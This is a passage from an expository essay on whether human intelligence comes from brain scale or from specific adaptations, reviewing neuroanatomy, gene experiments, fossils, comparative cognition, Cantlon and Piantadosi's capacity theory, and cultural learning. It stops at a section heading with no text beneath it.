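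Measuring the human prefrontal cortex by volume may also give a different result from counting its neurons, because the neurons there are spread out. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* found that the prefrontal region, as bounded by the corpus callosum, holds 10% of the human cortex's grey matter but only 7.6% of its neurons. The extra space probably holds neuronal branches and synapses. If so, the human prefrontal cortex has an ordinary share of the neurons but an unusually large amount of connecting tissue.

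### Association areas and long-range connections

The prefrontal cortex is one of several association areas, the parts of the cortex that combine information. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* reports that frontal, parietal and temporal association areas take up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. Chimpanzees fell between humans and macaques, as they would if the shares simply rose with brain size.

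Broca's area, which is important for speech, is harder to fit to a general trend. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* reports that its two parts on the left side, areas 44 and 45, are 6.6 and 6.0 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. If the growth of the cortex alone explained the larger figure, the exponent a would have to be about 1.4, but Donahue's group found 1.18 for the prefrontal cortex as a whole. Measuring the same areas in more species would show whether 1.4 is unusual.

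White matter gives the best anatomical evidence against the view that the human brain is just a scaled-up primate brain. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, scanned 11 primate species and found that humans differed most from the rest in the relative volume of their prefrontal white matter. Larger primate brains would normally rely more on local connections. By the scaling rule in *In the Light of Evolution*, tripling the number of neurons in the cortex increases the number with long-range fibres only about 2.5-fold. Extra long-range connections at the front of the human brain would go against that trend.

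We still don't know what the extra white matter does. It could contain more fibres from other regions, or its fibres could be thicker or more heavily branched. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, which a larger brain might need just to keep its distant parts working together.

### Slower development and a different reward system

Human brains also take longer to mature. Smaers and colleagues cite evidence that the activity of genes associated with synapses peaks about five years after birth in humans but within a few months in chimpanzees and macaques. The insulation of nerve fibres in the cortex is complete by sexual maturity in chimpanzees and macaques, but in humans it continues well into their twenties.

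A long childhood gives the brain more time to learn, so by the definition used here it is partly an increase in scale. It also changes what the brain learns from. A five-year-old's synapses are still forming, so years of conversation can shape them, while a chimpanzee's brain forms more of its connections in infancy.

The striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps animals learn from rewards, seems to have changed in ways that have little to do with size. Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* suggests that the change made humans more attentive to social signals and helped them learn language. In *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*, Raghanti and colleagues (2018) reported that the human striatum has more dopamine and less acetylcholine, two chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another, than that of other primates. A brain that finds other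 people more rewarding would learn different things from the same surroundings, and that would be a specific adaptation. However, although the chemical difference was measured directly, its effect on social behaviour is inferred from what these chemicals generally do.

### More neurons or different neurons?

Researchers can test genetic changes one at a time by adding a human gene to another animal. The three best-known examples are copies of older genes, and no other living ape has a working version of these copies.

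The gene ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago. Florio and colleagues (2015) put it into the brains of mouse embryos, where it increased the number of basal progenitors, cells that divide to produce neurons. In about half the cases, the normally smooth mouse cortex began to fold. Heide and colleagues (2020) then added the gene to marmoset monkeys and found a larger, more folded cortex with more neurons in its upper layers. They studied only fetuses, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how such a monkey would behave. Xing and colleagues (2021) found that mice that carried the gene into adulthood kept their larger cortex and had more flexible memories. The gene's main effect is to add neurons, although the upper layers gain the most, and those layers provide many of the connections between cortical areas.

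NOTCH2NL, a small family of genes, also increases the number of neurons, by delaying their production. Fiddes and colleagues (2018) deleted the genes from human stem cells and grew the cells into organoids, pea-sized pieces of brain-like tissue. The progenitors turned into neurons too early and the organoids stayed smaller. Adding one of the genes to mouse organoids delayed the change from progenitors to neurons. Suzuki and colleagues (2018) independently found that a NOTCH2NL gene makes human progenitors multiply for longer and eventually produce more neurons.

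The gene SRGAP2C changes the neurons themselves. It appeared between two and three million years ago and blocks the older gene it was copied from. Charrier and colleagues (2012) showed that blocking the older gene in mouse neurons slows the maturation of spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory signals, and leaves each neuron with more of them. Schmidt and colleagues (2021) bred mice with SRGAP2C active in the cortex and found that the additional connections came from other cortical neurons, both nearby and distant. These mice were also better at learning to tell sensory signals apart.

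The first two genes fit the scale view well. SRGAP2C fits it partly, because it adds synapses, and synapses count as scale too. But the additional connections come from particular places and mature more slowly, so the gene changes more than quantity. All these experiments measure what a gene does in a mouse, a marmoset or a dish, without the other genes that evolved alongside it in humans.

### Human glial cells in mice

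Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) instead changed the glia, the cells around the neurons. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning in adult mice*, they injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia. The mice had defective immune systems, so they did not reject the graft. As the mice grew up, human cells spread through their forebrains. Many became astrocytes, star-shaped cells that influence how synapses work. These astrocytes kept their large human size and passed calcium signals along about three times as fast as the mouse's own cells.

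Synapses in these mice strengthened more after use, and the mice did better on four learning tests: finding the exit of a maze, noticing that an object had moved, and learning to fear a place or a sound that came with a shock. Mice that received glial cells from other mice showed no improvement, so neither the injection itself nor simply having more glial cells explains the result.

This is good evidence that brains can learn faster without more neurons. It is much weaker evidence about what separates humans from chimpanzees, because no group of mice received chimpanzee cells. Glia from other apes or monkeys might help a mouse just as much. The tests also measured only how well mice learned things they can already learn. Faster learning would be valuable at any brain size, but it acts like more practice and doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of thinking.

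### Brain growth and the first tools

Fossil skulls show when the brain grew. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* gives a brain volume of about 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus africanus*, an early relative whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's. About three million years later, Neanderthals had about 1,500 millilitres, and modern humans have about 1,350. According to *Functional craniology and brain evolution*, most of the growth relative to body size began in the Middle Pleistocene, which started about 770,000 years ago.

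Limited energy from food may have held back brain growth. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the 60 billion neurons humans added since an ape-like ancestor use about 360 kilocalories a day, and she argues that cooking made it possible to get that much extra energy. If she is right, a new behaviour allowed the increase in scale. But archaeologists disagree about when cooking became routine, so it is hard to check whether the timing fits.

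Changes in tools and ornaments don't closely follow changes in brain size. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, and every known hominin (member of the human branch since it split from chimpanzees) of that time had a brain close to ape size. Handaxes appeared about 1.76 million years ago and changed very little for the next million years, even as brains grew. Brains had reached their modern size by about 300,000 years ago, but the early ornaments came later. Perforated shells from Blombos Cave in South Africa that appear to be beads are 76,000 years old, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition*, and a Moroccan site has older ones.

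Sarah Constantin's essay *Is Human Intelligence Simple?* raises the question of what evidence like this can show. The pace of invention alone can't establish whether the brain changed in one simple way or in many. One simple change could still lead to slow progress if people then needed thousands of generations to build up useful knowledge, and a sudden burst of inventions could come from a larger population or just from better-preserved sites. Archaeologists can often tell that people were making beads by a certain date, but not whether anyone could have made them earlier or how many genetic changes bead-making required.

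Skulls preserve some evidence of reorganisation, because the brain leaves an imprint on the bone. Bruner (2017), in *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System*, wrote that there was so far no fossil evidence of frontal lobe evolution, since the pattern of folds had been similar for at least two million years. *The primitive brain of early Homo* (Ponce de León and colleagues, 2021) later disputed this. It reported ape-like frontal lobes in skulls about 1.8 million years old from Dmanisi in Georgia, and dated the human-like arrangement to between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. If that holds up, the frontal lobes changed well before most of the growth in brain size.

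The brain's overall shape kept changing after its size stopped increasing. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found that human braincases from 300,000 years ago were as large as ours but longer and lower. Braincases reached the rounded modern form only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Shape therefore fits the date of the beads better than size does, but two slow changes over the same period may be unrelated.

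### Large-brained Neanderthals and small-brained humans

Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, so if size were all that mattered, Neanderthals should have thought about as well as we do. Archaeologists long assumed that they didn't, but a research summary from Cambridge University Press reports that both groups used pigment, wore ornaments and made engravings and simple paintings. It suggests that the differences between them were more social than cognitive. This fits the scale view, but both groups could also have inherited the same adaptations from a common ancestor.

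Geneticists have looked for brain differences that can't be seen in skulls. Pinson and colleagues (2022) found that the modern human version of the gene TKTL1, which differs from the Neanderthal version by a single amino acid, produces more neurons in developing tissue. Herai and colleagues (2023) replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version, so the modern version can't be essential to being a modern human.

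*Homo floresiensis* challenges the scale view more directly. It was about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, and had a brain of about 430 millilitres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Excavators found its bones with stone flakes struck from larger stones, and wild chimpanzees have never been seen making such flakes on purpose. Researchers initially reported that it also used fire and hunted dwarf elephants. They now attribute the traces of fire to modern humans who arrived later, and the elephant bones don't show clearly whether it hunted the animals or scavenged them.

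*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa roughly 240,000 to 335,000 years ago and had a brain of about 460 to 610 millilitres. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it had buried its dead deep in a cave and engraved the walls. Most of the journal's reviewers found the evidence inadequate, and Martinón-Torres and colleagues (2023) argued that natural processes could explain the bones' position and that nobody had dated the engravings. Berger's team has since added evidence and still defends the burials. Holloway and colleagues (2018) had already found that the species' frontal lobes were similar in shape to those of larger-brained humans, which would at least show that reorganisation doesn't need a large brain.

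The flakes from Flores are therefore the firmest evidence. They show that a hominin with a brain about a third the size of ours could make simple stone tools, perhaps using skills inherited from larger-brained ancestors. They don't show whether it could have done the other things people do. The tools may be simple because its abilities were limited, but small populations can also have simple toolkits.

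### Do people with larger brains score higher?

Among living people, brain volume and test scores are only loosely related. Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24. Combining studies can exaggerate a result if weak findings stay unpublished, so a single large study with a plan registered in advance is a useful check. Nave and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, ran such a study with 13,608 people from the UK Biobank. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test, after allowing for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry.

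The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for statistically. If brain volume and test scores have a correlation of 0.24, volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. At 0.19, it accounts for under 4%. Even that share may not be an effect of volume, since good nutrition in childhood, for example, could increase both brain volume and test scores.

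Brain size can explain little of the variation in intelligence among people and still have mattered a great deal in human evolution, because people's brains differ far less in size from one another than from a chimpanzee's. In Donahue's scans, human grey matter volume had a standard deviation of 55 cm³, while the gap between the average human and the average chimpanzee was 378 cm³, or almost seven standard deviations.

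Applying the human correlation to chimpanzees would be just as misleading. With a correlation of 0.24, one standard deviation of brain volume goes with 3.6 IQ points, so the seven standard deviations between chimpanzees and humans would correspond to about 25 points. But people who score 25 points below average still talk fluently, and chimpanzees don't talk. Either the effect of size is much steeper somewhere between a chimpanzee's brain and ours, or something else changed as well. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what a brain can do with additional capacity.

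## Can more capacity alone produce new kinds of thinking?

Cantlon and Piantadosi have made the most detailed case that more capacity alone can produce new kinds of thinking. They define information capacity as how fast a mind can store information and pass it between its parts. Someone with more of it can keep more items in mind at once, hold them for longer and learn from fewer examples. In their theory, evolution increased this one capacity in humans. Language, mathematics, complex tools and reasoning about other minds then followed, because people could learn things that an ape can't keep in mind.

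### Why not one special ability?

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to a single inherited ability, such as grammar or inferring what other people think. A mutation that gave people grammar would not explain why they also make better tools, and an instinct for cooperation would not explain algebra. Children also have to learn most of what sets people apart, including skills that can't have evolved. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* gives tying shoes and taking the bus as examples.

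Someone could combine the theories that each propose a single adaptation, and suppose a separate adaptation for each ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that such a theory can explain any difference by adding another adaptation. They also point out that the separate theories contradict one another, since according to each, people are ordinary primates outside the domain it explains. The second objection works against the theories as published. The first is weaker, because human evolution may really have involved many changes, even if that makes the combined theory hard to test.

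Cantlon and Piantadosi's best argument is that every test of a special ability also tests memory, attention and learning speed, and that no experiment has adequately separated the special ability from these general ones. For example, if a monkey fails to learn a rule of grammar but also forgets the start of a sentence before reaching the end, the failure doesn't show that it lacks grammar.

Their theory makes three predictions. Other animals should have some success on tests of abilities thought to be uniquely human. People should do better than other animals even on basic tasks that need none of those abilities. And a small increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new kind of behaviour.

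The first prediction holds up fairly well. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match one pair of identical objects with another identical pair, and crows have done similar tasks. In another experiment, people and macaques learned sequences of symbols that fitted two rules, one of them nested like brackets within brackets. Adults from the United States and the Amazon and American children all tended to apply the nested rule to new symbols, and children with better working memory used it more. Macaques used it only after extra training.

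These results are evidence against the view that animals have none of the ability in question. They don't support an explanation based on capacity over one based on a special adaptation that other species have in a weaker form. An animal may also pass a test using a different process from the one people use.

### How much faster do people learn?

For the second prediction, Cantlon and Piantadosi collected results from many laboratories:

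| Task | People | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd object out of three, 90% correct | 96 trials at age six, 203 at ages three to five | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials, monkeys 3,508; cats and raccoons still at chance after 4,800 |
| Learning to recognise pictures | Over 2,500 in about 5 hours | Baboons 3,500–5,000 in 3–5 years; pigeons 1,000 in 700 sessions |
| Telling sequences apart, 90% correct | 30 trials | Macaques 400 trials |
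| Repeating a series of locations | Better than chance with up to six | Baboons consistently better than chance only with three or four |

The first task is especially useful because it uses arbitrary pieces of wood, and natural selection can hardly have prepared anyone for that. Chimpanzees needed 23 times as many trials as six-year-olds, but part of the gap probably comes from earlier learning, since a six-year-old has played sorting games and knows the word "different". Six-year-olds also needed only half as many trials as younger children, even though, as Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves say, people have their full number of cortical neurons before birth.

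Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people can remember over 200,000 pictures, about 50 times as many as baboons. Labels may explain part of this gap, because a picture is easier to store when a person can describe it as "a red kettle on a chair". But the gap is large enough that labels are unlikely to explain all of it.

Chimpanzees come closest to people on a number task. Numerals flash briefly on a touchscreen, and the animal must then press their locations in order. Chimpanzees practised for a year, with four 50-trial sessions a week, and then took a new test against people in which the numerals appeared for less than a second. With five numerals they were generally within the human range, and with six they scored 65% against 80% for people. The year of practice may have helped, but the results show that a chimpanzee can remember at least five locations in order.

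Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a child and a bonobo raised with similar exposure to spoken language and a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could follow new instructions and use word order to tell "Put some water in the coke" from the reverse, but it struggled with sentences like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

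Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute that failure to the number of things the bonobo had to keep in mind. The sentence about Kelly does involve three things, one more than the sentence about coke, but it also joins two nouns with "and", so the difficulty could be grammatical. Testing sentences with three things and no "and", such as "Take the ball from the box to Kelly", would help separate the two explanations. The comparison also involves only one animal and one child.

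### Mistakes with only two items

The evidence on sequences has a rival explanation. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) combined 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. It found that animals confuse a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or even with green followed by green. Some of these errors persist after thousands of trials.

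Cantlon and Piantadosi use this work as evidence of limited capacity, but Ghirlanda and colleagues concluded more specifically that people store the order of events and other animals don't. *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language* proposes that each event leaves an animal with a memory trace that fades. Suppose a trace starts at strength 1 and halves by the end of the next light. After a red light and then a green one, the animal has a red trace of 0.5 and a green trace of 1. After green then red, the strengths are reversed. The animal can often choose correctly by comparing strengths, but similar sequences leave similar traces, so they are easy to mix up.

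Mistakes with two lights are hard for the capacity theory to explain, because a memory with room for four items should have no trouble with two. The mistakes might arise because recording the order takes more information than recording which lights came on, but for two different lights the order adds only one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, five people averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials, while bonobos did not remember sequences with any precision. Reindl and colleagues objected in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that earlier studies had compared animals only with adult humans, whose practice at counting, music and reading may have improved their memory for order. They also reported that both humans and chimpanzees find sequences with a causal logic easier. Lind, Wartel and colleagues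 replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* (2025) that the new results are consistent with a human advantage. If humans have an advantage specifically in remembering order, one of the best pieces of evidence for general capacity is instead evidence for an adaptation.

### Why would a pattern need four items?

The third prediction matters most because it is supposed to explain how more of the same ability becomes a new one. Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate it with the sequence ABAB. A learner has to hold all four letters in memory to notice that AB repeats, because AB and ABA are too short to contain it twice.

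They support this with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to produce a sequence. If the program is shorter than the sequence, the learner has found a pattern. If it isn't, the learner might as well memorise the letters. A toy version shows why four is a turning point. Suppose a program can contain letters and the instruction "twice", which repeats everything after it, and that each letter or instruction costs one unit:

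- AA costs two units as letters and two as "twice A", so the rule saves nothing.
- ABA costs three units as letters, and no program is shorter.
- ABAB costs four units as letters but only three as "twice AB".
- ABABABAB costs eight units as letters and four as "twice twice AB".

No sequence of three letters or fewer has a shorter program in this toy language. The exact threshold depends on which instructions are available and how much each adds to a program's length. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's richer model, patterns became detectable once the model could use more than four or five items in memory. Four letters are also weak evidence of a rule. If someone picks As and Bs at random, a four-letter sequence has a 1 in 4 chance of being the same two-letter unit twice, but an eight-letter sequence has only a 1 in 64 chance of being such a unit four times. A learner with more memory can therefore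 be more confident that a pattern is real.

But a learner doesn't have to hold the whole pattern at once. An animal that sees ABAB many times can learn that B follows A and A follows B, then predict each letter by remembering only the one before it. The abstract rule behind ABAB, CDCD and EFEF is that each item matches the one before last, which requires remembering only two items. The four-item limit applies to a learner that keeps nothing from earlier sequences, but animals have long-term memories. A baboon that can remember thousands of pictures can also gather evidence for a rule over many trials.

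Some patterns do require more memory capacity. To recognise that ABBA and CDDC follow the same rule, a learner has to remember the first item until the fourth arrives and check that the middle two match. But a chimpanzee that can remember five numerals in order should have enough capacity for this. If it still fails to find the rule, the number of items it can remember can't be the whole explanation. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that well-practised numerals are easier to remember than new relations. But then capacity varies by task, and a single global number can't describe it.

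### What the space hierarchy theorem proves

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to computer science. By the space hierarchy theorem, a computer can solve more problems if its memory is allowed to grow faster as its inputs get longer. But adding a second memory tape to the standard theoretical computer does not let it solve any new problems.

The proof constructs a problem that a computer with the smaller memory can't solve. It uses a program that takes the text of any other program, simulates that program reading its own text within the smaller memory limit, and gives the opposite answer. The larger memory has room for this simulation. No program within the smaller limit can always give the same answers, because when the input is its own text, the correct answer is the opposite of the one it gives.

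An older result shows that a computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)), for an input of n symbols, can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could handle. It cannot check for the nested pattern of any number of As followed by an equal number of Bs, because it would have to count the As. Each extra bit of memory roughly doubles how far a machine can count, so three bits reach 7 and six bits reach 63.

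These theorems show that memory can limit what a machine does, but they don't show that a human brain crossed such a limit:

- They concern how memory grows with the length of the input. A chimpanzee's brain and a human's each have a fixed amount of memory, and tripling a fixed amount doesn't change how it grows. By the theorem's standards both brains belong in the same class.
- The amount of memory at the threshold in the older result is tiny. For a billion symbols, log(log(n)) is about five bits, and any ape has far more than that.
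- The space hierarchy theorem proves that some harder problem exists. It doesn't say that the problem is grammar, or anything else an animal would need.
- Both results are about what a computer can do with the right program. An animal has to find the program by learning.

Being able to count to 63 instead of 7 with a little more memory supports the claim that small increases in capacity can greatly extend an ability, but the ability is still counting. To show that more capacity alone produces a new kind of thinking, one also has to show that some valuable skill becomes learnable only above a certain capacity, and that this threshold lies between the capacities of apes and humans.

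### What would a scaling law predict for a larger brain?

Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite neural networks, whose performance improves with size and sometimes seems to improve suddenly. Scaling laws quantify the steady improvement. Applying them to brains requires treating neurons or synapses as parameters and assuming that brains improve with size as language models do, so the results are only illustrations.

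In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, a model's loss is proportional to N^−0.076 when data is plentiful, where N is the number of parameters. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, only the part of the loss due to limited size shrinks with N, in proportion to N^−0.34. Tripling N cuts the loss by about 8% in Kaplan's formula and cuts the size-related part by about 31% in Hoffmann's. If N stands for brain size, a 10% larger brain gives reductions of about 0.7% and 3.2%.

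| Predicted fall | 10% larger | Three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, Kaplan | 0.7% | 8.0% |
| Size penalty alone, Hoffmann | 3.2% | 31% |
| Total loss of a model like Chinchilla, Hoffmann | 0.14% | 1.3% |

The two formulas disagree five- to six-fold on total loss. Kaplan's treats all of the loss as removable by a larger model, while Hoffmann's has a floor that Chinchilla is already close to. Nobody knows where a brain would fall on such a curve. In both formulas, though, tripling size helps about ten times as much as increasing it by 10%, because it takes about eleven and a half compounded 10% increases to triple it.

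For Chinchilla, a 1.3% fall in loss is about 0.026 units. The predicted gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher is about 0.057 with Hoffmann's published constants and less than half that with the refitted ones. Chinchilla still scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on exam questions. A small change in loss can therefore go with a noticeable change in ability, but the scaling law doesn't predict how much ability would change if a brain tripled in size.

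### A puzzle about differences between people

If returns to size are this slow, differences among people are hard to explain. Beren (2022), in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, points out that human brains vary less than twofold in size, yet people differ greatly in what they can do. Goriely (2024) gives a mean brain weight for men of 1,390 grams, with a standard deviation of 120 grams. A brain 10% heavier than average is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly one man in eight has a brain at least that heavy. Given the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, a brain that size would predict about 4 extra IQ points. The mathematician Gauss had a brain of 1,492 grams, heavier than only about 80% of men's.

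If every further 10% added the same 4 points, tripling would add nearly 50 points, about twice the straight-line estimate for chimpanzees and humans. Most people who score 50 points below average can still talk, so this doesn't explain the difference between the two species either.

Beren considers four ways out of the puzzle:

- Many tasks may become solvable at nearly the same level of loss, so that a tiny improvement opens up a large number of them.
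- The differences may really be small. We notice them because IQ tests leave out the many things that everyone can do and the many things that no one can.
- Harmful mutations may make some brains noisier than others of the same size.
- People's brains may differ in design, so that some get more out of each neuron.

Beren favours a mixture of the first and the third and, to a lesser extent, the second. The first would support Cantlon and Piantadosi's view, because a modest increase in capacity could then produce abilities that look new. But it is a conjecture about how tasks are distributed, and nobody has measured that distribution for human thought.

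A 20-step argument succeeds 82% of the time if each step goes right 99% of the time, but only 36% of the time if each step goes right 95% of the time. A slightly noisier brain of the same size could therefore recognise faces well but be much worse at long proofs. Reducing noise isn't an increase in scale, although a larger brain might reduce noise by averaging over more neurons.

Readers commenting on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* also suggest that people learn from different data because they pay attention to different things, and that their synapses may follow slightly different learning rules. One reader compares human brains to models trained with random settings on faulty hardware. The effect of size would be hard to see in any one comparison between individuals, but the faults would average out in comparisons between species. This would explain why brain size matters so little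 among people but might still matter a lot between people and apes. Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences within a species, so they don't need to explain this pattern.

Brain size may also be a poor stand-in for neuron number. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons.

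### Can anyone measure capacity separately from performance?

To test the theory that people learn faster because they have more capacity, researchers need a measure of capacity other than learning speed. Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss several methods, such as timing simple choices, using people's guesses about the next letter to estimate how many bits they have absorbed, and comparing how quickly learning curves rise and where they level off. All of these methods measure performance on some task, but researchers can avoid circularity by measuring capacity on one task and using it to predict the results of a very different one in advance. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that measuring capacity directly is difficult, and they list causal tests as future work.

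Existing measures of how much more capacity people have also differ. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution doubled it. Yet in their own evidence, monkeys' memories fade three times as fast as people's, chimpanzees need 23 times as many trials as six-year-olds to learn the oddity rule, and people may remember 50 times as many pictures as baboons. One underlying quantity could affect different tasks by different amounts, but the theory doesn't predict the ratio for each task.

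Neuron counts would provide an independent measure of capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that capacity comes from a denser cortex, but the counts and volumes given earlier imply that human grey matter is less dense than that of chimpanzees, with about 32 million neurons per cubic centimetre compared with 45 to 52 million. These figures are rough because they combine separate studies. They suggest that any human advantage lies in the total number of neurons, but totals don't easily explain the abilities of ravens and whales.

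Greater capacity is an adaptation in the biologist's sense, but whether it is also one in the narrower sense depends on how the brain gained it. More neurons of the same kind could provide more storage. But their definition of capacity also includes passing information between parts of the mind, which might require new long-range connections that a larger ape brain would not have grown. If so, evidence for greater capacity would not always be evidence for scale. Small changes are also hard to rule out from brain size, because a specific ability may need only a small network, as *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* notes.

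### Crows that make tools but don't understand partners

General capacity should help an animal in every domain. New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild and reason well about physical causes, so they ought to be good at social problems too.

In *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, Jelbert, Singh and colleagues (2015) tested two groups of six crows. One crow had a stone, and its partner in the next cage could reach a box that released food for both when a stone fell in. All twelve crows started passing the stone within 21 trials, which looks like teamwork.

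The researchers then gave the second group a choice. Each crow had one stone, which it could use to get dog food from a box it could work alone or pass towards the shared box, which held meat but needed a partner. A crow that understood the partner's role would pass the stone only when the partner was there. On average, the crows passed it in 6 of 20 trials with a partner and 4.7 of 20 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the first trial of each block, they passed it equally often with or without a partner.

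Jelbert and colleagues think the crows were repeating their training, in which putting stones near the hole had worked. They conclude that at least some aspects of intelligence evolve separately for different domains. Elephants, by comparison, will wait up to 45 seconds for a partner before starting a joint task, and chimpanzees will fetch one.

Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that species have specialised functions, and argue that social instincts mainly affect how often an animal meets something it can learn from. New Caledonian crows live in small family groups, so they may have failed because they had little chance to learn what partners are for. Raising some crows with daily practice at joint tasks would test this. The experiment was also small, and another group might include a bird that understands that it needs a partner. For now, though, the results suggest that an animal that can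 learn about causes in one domain won't necessarily learn about them in another.

### The signs from 40,000 years ago

*Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* connects Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory to archaeology. The study examined lines, notches, crosses and dots on 260 objects, many carved from mammoth ivory, from caves in south-western Germany. It measured how often signs repeat and how unpredictable the next one is. Using these measures, computer classifiers generally did no better at telling the sequences from the earliest protocuneiform than if they had always guessed the more common kind. The study takes this as evidence of the carvers' information capacity.

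The signs followed patterns. Figurines of animals and people carried sequences with about 15% more information than those on tools, and crosses appeared on horses and mammoths but never on human figures. But these measurements are weak evidence of the makers' mental limits, because someone who keeps a tally with repeated notches may be able to do much more. The study also has no sequences made by apes or earlier humans, so it can't show that an increase in capacity made the signs possible.

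The later history of the two systems also suggests that writing needed more than capacity. The sequences from the German caves showed no significant change in information density over about 10,000 years. In Mesopotamia, the number of signs grew from 47 to 838 within 150 to 350 years, as the economy grew and scribes had more to record.

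## How much of human intelligence comes from learning from others?

The scribes who used Mesopotamia's 838 signs learned nearly all of them from other scribes. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, most distinctively human abilities also come from learning from others. On this view, people are not much better than other apes at working things out alone, but they are far better at learning from one another, and what there is to learn has grown over thousands of generations.

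*Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition* (MacLean, 2016) quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, in which a child survives alone on a desert island. They suspect that, as an adult, this person would think only a little differently from a great ape. Evidence has to come instead from toddlers, apes raised by people and past societies. Even if Tomasello and Rakoczy are right, we would still need to explain how people became so good at culture.

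### Three accounts of what people inherit

Tomasello argues that humans have an adaptation for sharing attention and goals. Around their first birthday, children start pointing at things just to get someone else to look too. Apes can learn to point when they want food, but according to MacLean they don't point simply to share information. Chimpanzees can also work out what a rival sees, but they use this mainly to compete. Tomasello thinks people inherit both the skill and the desire to form a joint "we" with a partner, and that language, teaching and shared rules develop from this. Moll and Tomasello (2007) add that years of cooperating with others lead children to build new and more powerful ways of representing the world.

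Henrich puts more weight on the knowledge itself. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did, and it may have slowly poisoned them. Their human brains didn't make up for their lack of local knowledge. Henrich argues that people inherit brains and bodies that evolved to depend on culture, and tendencies that make them good at acquiring such knowledge, like copying the most successful or respected people.

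In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that people learn from others how to think as well as what to think. She thinks children learn through social interaction to imitate, use language and understand other people's minds, much as they learn to read. She later extended the idea to metacognition. In her view, people genetically inherit a more tolerant temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general-purpose learning and memory. Such learning and memory are close to what Cantlon and Piantadosi call capacity, so a supporter of scale could accept much of Heyes's list of inherited traits.

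Reading shows that people can acquire a specialised mental mechanism by learning, as Heyes proposes. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have given people a special mechanism for reading it, yet skilled readers recognise words automatically and use a specialised patch of cortex to do so. Imitation may also be learned. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) trained people to move their little finger when they saw someone move an index finger, and the reverse. Normally, watching a finger move prepares the matching muscle in one's own hand, but after training it prepared the other finger's muscle. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no sign that newborns imitate.

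The evidence about understanding other minds is similar. Deaf children brought together in new schools in Nicaragua created a sign language from the 1970s onwards. Pyers and Senghas (2009) found that the first signers, by then adults, had few signs for mental states and often failed to predict what someone with a false belief would do. They improved over the next two years as they picked up such signs from younger signers. MacLean argues against Heyes by citing studies in which skills for reasoning about minds develop at about the same age in very different cultures. That fits a genetic timetable better, but children everywhere may get the experience they need at about the same age, since every culture has talkative adults.

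Schooling also raises scores on intelligence tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education added roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. Some of that gain may come from getting better at particular kinds of questions rather than at thinking in general.

These disputes are hard to state in terms of what is innate. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, argues that "innate or learned" leaves out a third source of information. A child who learns to process a poisonous plant has neither inherited the method in her genes nor tested it for herself. She relies on trial and error by people who died long ago. (A language model trained on human text relies on the same source.)

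### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

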